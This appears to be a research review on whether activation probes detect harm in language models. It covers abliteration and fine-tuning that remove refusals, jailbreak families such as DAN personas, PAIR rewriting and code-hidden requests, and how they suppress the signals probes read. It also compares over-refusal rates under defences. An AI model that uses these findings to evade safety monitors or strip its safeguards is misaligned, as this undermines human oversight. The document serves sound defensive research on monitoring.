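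Suppose a model has learned general chemistry, and a user asks how to make a compound whose toxicity no training text mentions. The model could work out each step from similar reactions without computing what the product does to a person, even if the danger follows from other things it has learned. Its activations would then represent the recipe but not the danger. A developer who filtered dangerous topics out of the training data might create such a model by accident, if the filter removed the discussions of harm and left the chemistry. None of the studies here tests the premise for harms that a model hasn't learned to associate with danger.

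Fine-tuning could also remove the judgement from a model that once had it. Kabir and Tiganj made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests in three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate harmful replies.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded the model's own replies when a judge model rated them as violating a safety policy.
- Abliteration edited the parameters to suppress the refusal direction.

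Reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning and abliteration all produced models that complied with almost every harmful request. When asked whether each request violated a safety policy, the models trained with reinforcement learning answered about as well as the original models, but those trained with supervised fine-tuning did much worse. The effect of abliteration depended on the model.

Kabir and Tiganj conclude that supervised fine-tuning destroys the internal representation of harm. In a second test, which they cite as support, they told each model to reflect on safety before answering and rated its replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

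| Training | Qwen, without reflection | Qwen, with reflection | Llama, without reflection | Llama, with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 |

The Qwen results fit their conclusion. The Llama results don't, because reflection helped about equally after either kind of training.

Asking a model whether a request is harmful is also different from applying a probe to its activations. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the models' general abilities, so they may have become worse at answering the question while their activations still distinguished harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues measured the activations directly after fine-tuning models on 50 to 400 harmful examples. The models began to accept harmful requests that were not in the training data, but the harmfulness signal at the end of the user's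 message hardly changed. A direct test would be to apply a probe built on the original model to Kabir and Tiganj's supervised fine-tuned models. The result would matter most to companies that let customers fine-tune hosted models, since someone who has the parameters can run the model without a probe.

If a fine-tuned model no longer represents a judgement of harm, a detector might still find signs that it is generating harmful text. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues that one mechanism serves many types of harm. It compares ordinary models with pruned ones, which have had some parameters removed, after fine-tuning both on Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. The ordinary Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.300 for harmfulness and the pruned one scored 0.036. The gap was much smaller for Qwen2.5-32B (0.224 and 0.153). These results concern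 the models' behaviour, so they don't show whether a probe could detect the mechanism.

A model can also produce harm without representing it when it completes one part of a harmful task and that part has a harmless use. The text contains no harm, so even a better model would have none to represent.

### Location

Even if a model can represent harm, a jailbreak may weaken the signal where the probe reads it. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested this on four chat models with 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful prompts. ChatGPT rewrote each harmful prompt into a harmless one with mostly the same words. The difference between the two versions' average activations at a middle layer gave a harmfulness direction. The researchers then compared this direction with the activations of successful jailbreaks.

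Most of the successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal at the end of the prompt, but the size of the drop didn't predict success. On Vicuna 13B, hiding the request among verse-writing tasks produced one of the largest drops but succeeded only 33% of the time. On a Qwen model, an "evil confidant" persona produced a small drop but succeeded 97% of the time. The signal fell much less on MPT 7B, the fourth model. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They also measured the signal only for successful jailbreaks, so failed attempts with the same disguise may have lowered it just as much.

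*JailbreakLens* found similar variation across jailbreaks. On Llama 2 7B, probes classed three kinds of successful jailbreak as safe at every layer, including one that turns the request into a code-completion task and one that nests it in layers of fiction. They classed AutoDAN, which evolves a template, and PAIR, which uses another model to rewrite the prompt, as harmful in the last layers. *JailbreakLens* also reports that most jailbreaks passed as safe in roughly the first ten layers, but this is weak evidence that they deceived the model, since the probes were not yet accurate on plain prompts in those layers.

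The probes may have been detecting refusal as well as harm. For two of the three probe types, converting the probe's direction into words gave words like "Sure" at one end and "cannot" and "Sorry" at the other.

*HARC* (2026) supports this reading in newer models. Chua, Wu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with three attacks, measuring harmfulness and refusal at the two prompt positions that Zhao and colleagues had identified. They then repeated the measurements on the reply, using directions computed from the first 32 tokens of harmful, refused and benign replies. The table shows the pattern for successful attacks on Llama.

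| Attack | Harm signal, prompt | Refusal signal, prompt | Both signals, reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona (DAN) | present | suppressed | strong |
| Rewriting (PAIR) | suppressed | present | strong |
| Request hidden in code (CodeAttack) | suppressed | suppressed | moderate |

A harm probe applied to the prompt would therefore miss the rewritten requests, though a refusal probe might flag them. That could be why PAIR prompts appeared harmful in *JailbreakLens*. The pattern also contradicts *HARC*'s general claim that successful attacks suppress refusal while the model processes the prompt.

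The signal's return in the reply is the most hopeful result for monitoring. Chua and colleagues used it to build a defence, fine-tuning the models so that harmful inputs activate both directions together, in the prompt and in the reply. This cut the average success rate of attacks by a factor of about 4.7 on both models. The training also directly rewarded refusals of harmful prompts, so this doesn't prove that the harm signal caused the improvement.

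The results on replies may also overstate how well probes work. Chua and colleagues compared jailbroken replies with replies to ordinary safe prompts, and the two differ in more than harmfulness. They also plotted the signals at their peak token for each attack. They report no detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

In *Align in Depth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the comparison harder by rewriting AdvBench requests into benign ones with similar wording and applying the same two jailbreak methods to both versions. Linear probes at the last prompt token of Llama-3-8B were almost perfect on requests without a jailbreak. On jailbroken requests, their accuracy fell to about 80%, a tenfold increase in error rate.

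The researchers apparently trained separate probes on the disguised prompts, so the experiment doesn't test transfer. Training on the disguise should have made the task easier. But they used only 10% of the prompts for training, at most about 52 of AdvBench's 520 harmful prompts, so a probe trained on more data might do better.

Zhang and colleagues also found that harmful and benign replies became harder to separate as harmful text accumulated, which seems to conflict with *HARC*. They trained a new probe for each layer and token position, so an outdated direction can't explain the decline. Their benign replies came from prompts with the same disguise, which may explain the disagreement. In their examples, the useful content began after about 16 tokens for one attack and 187 for another, so directions computed from the first 32 tokens could suit some attacks better than others. When a conversation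 escalates gradually, the earlier turns can also make a probe flag less of the same harmful reply.

Probes therefore often fail to find a representation of harm at the end of a prompt. It is unresolved whether they can reliably find one in the reply. Settling this would require testing them against matched benign replies at a strict false-alarm rate.

### Direction

If a signal of harm is present but a probe trained on other attacks misses it, adding a few examples of the new attack family to the training data should improve detection a lot. Verma and colleagues' classifier improved this way on requests inside Python code, but it may have learned a difference between data sources instead of harm.

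Ball and colleagues offer indirect evidence that different disguises have something in common. For each type of jailbreak, they subtracted the average activation of the plain requests from that of the disguised ones. Most pairs of these "jailbreak vectors" had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Subtracting one type's vector from the activations while the model was answering also stopped most of the previously successful jailbreaks of other types. With any of the vectors, at most 14% of these attacks still worked on average, compared with 57% to 71% with a random vector of the same size.

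This is promising for transfer, but the vectors describe what a disguise adds to a request, not the harm in it, so a detector based on them would detect signs of an attack. The experiment included no benign requests in the same disguises, so it can't show how often such a detector would flag them.

The shared component may also cover only some jailbreak families. In *NeuroBreak*, an expert used a visual tool to analyse Llama-3-8B. Disabling neurons that helped the model resist AutoDAN weakened its defence against two other template-based attacks much more than against TAP, which rewrites the request itself. This was one person's exploration with 100 prompts per attack, but *HARC* reports a similar split between persona and rewriting attacks.

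*NeuroBreak* also shows how much the meaning of a direction depends on its labels. Its "harmful" direction came from probes trained on prompts that already contained attacks. In the middle layers, successful jailbreaks moved towards the harmful side and failed ones moved away, which appears to be the opposite of what Ball and colleagues found. This is probably because the labels recorded whether the attack produced harmful output, so the probes learned to predict compliance. A high score from these probes therefore means something different from a high score on the harmfulness direction.

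The premise that models represent harm along the same direction across jailbreaks holds partially, and it holds better among attacks that work in similar ways. Fomin's probes lose accuracy on datasets left out of training, which is consistent with this, but they could also lose accuracy if the harm signal were weaker in those datasets.

### Detecting the subject instead

A developer who doubts that a model must represent harm in order to produce it can train a probe to detect a dangerous subject, such as work with a particular class of pathogens, whatever the user wants to do with it. The model must represent the subject to give a useful answer. The probe doesn't require it to represent the danger as well, because the developer has already judged the subject dangerous.

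This would help with the hypothetical chemist's recipe if the compound belongs to a class the developer has listed. It would also help with a fine-tuned model that treats the subject as ordinary, and with fragments of a harmful task that are recognisably about the subject. It wouldn't help with fragments about everyday matters or with a compound outside the listed classes. The model would still need to represent the subject at the location and along the direction that the probe reads.

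Flagging prompts by subject causes false alarms on legitimate work. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 5,000 concern the listed subject and 100 of those are attempts at misuse. A probe that flags 95% of prompts on the subject and nothing else catches 95 attacks. It also flags 4,655 legitimate prompts, so about 2% of its alarms are real. Its false-alarm rate is 0.47% across all legitimate prompts, but 95% for a researcher asking legitimate questions on the subject.

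None of these studies compares a probe for a subject with a probe for harm on the same jailbreaks. The closest evidence on the drawback of probing for a subject comes from Zhang and colleagues, who measured how often defended models refuse benign prompts that contain sensitive terms. Their prompts came from OR-Bench, including a hard subset that even strong models tend to refuse. The table shows the refusal rates for Llama-3-8B.

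| Defence | OR-Bench sample | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 11.9% | 84.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 53.7% | 99.2% |
| Refusal check on copies with random tokens dropped | 26.2% | 97.5% |
| The researchers' own fine-tuning | 10.1% | 81.5% |

These results measure a model's refusals rather than a probe's alarms, and the researchers counted any reply that wasn't a direct answer as a refusal. Still, circuit breakers made the model refuse more than four times as many ordinary sensitive prompts. The researchers' method, which trains the model to give a related harmless answer instead of a refusal, didn't increase refusals. How much a defence increases refusals therefore depends partly on what it does after detecting something sensitive.

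A subject probe is much easier to justify as the first stage of a cascade. In the example above, it would send 4,750 prompts a day to a guard model, less than 0.5% of traffic, and the legitimate users would notice nothing if the guard model cleared them. Anthropic's cyber probe for Claude Fable 5.1 appears to work this way. But the guard model must then distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker using only the text, which may not be enough on dual-use questions.
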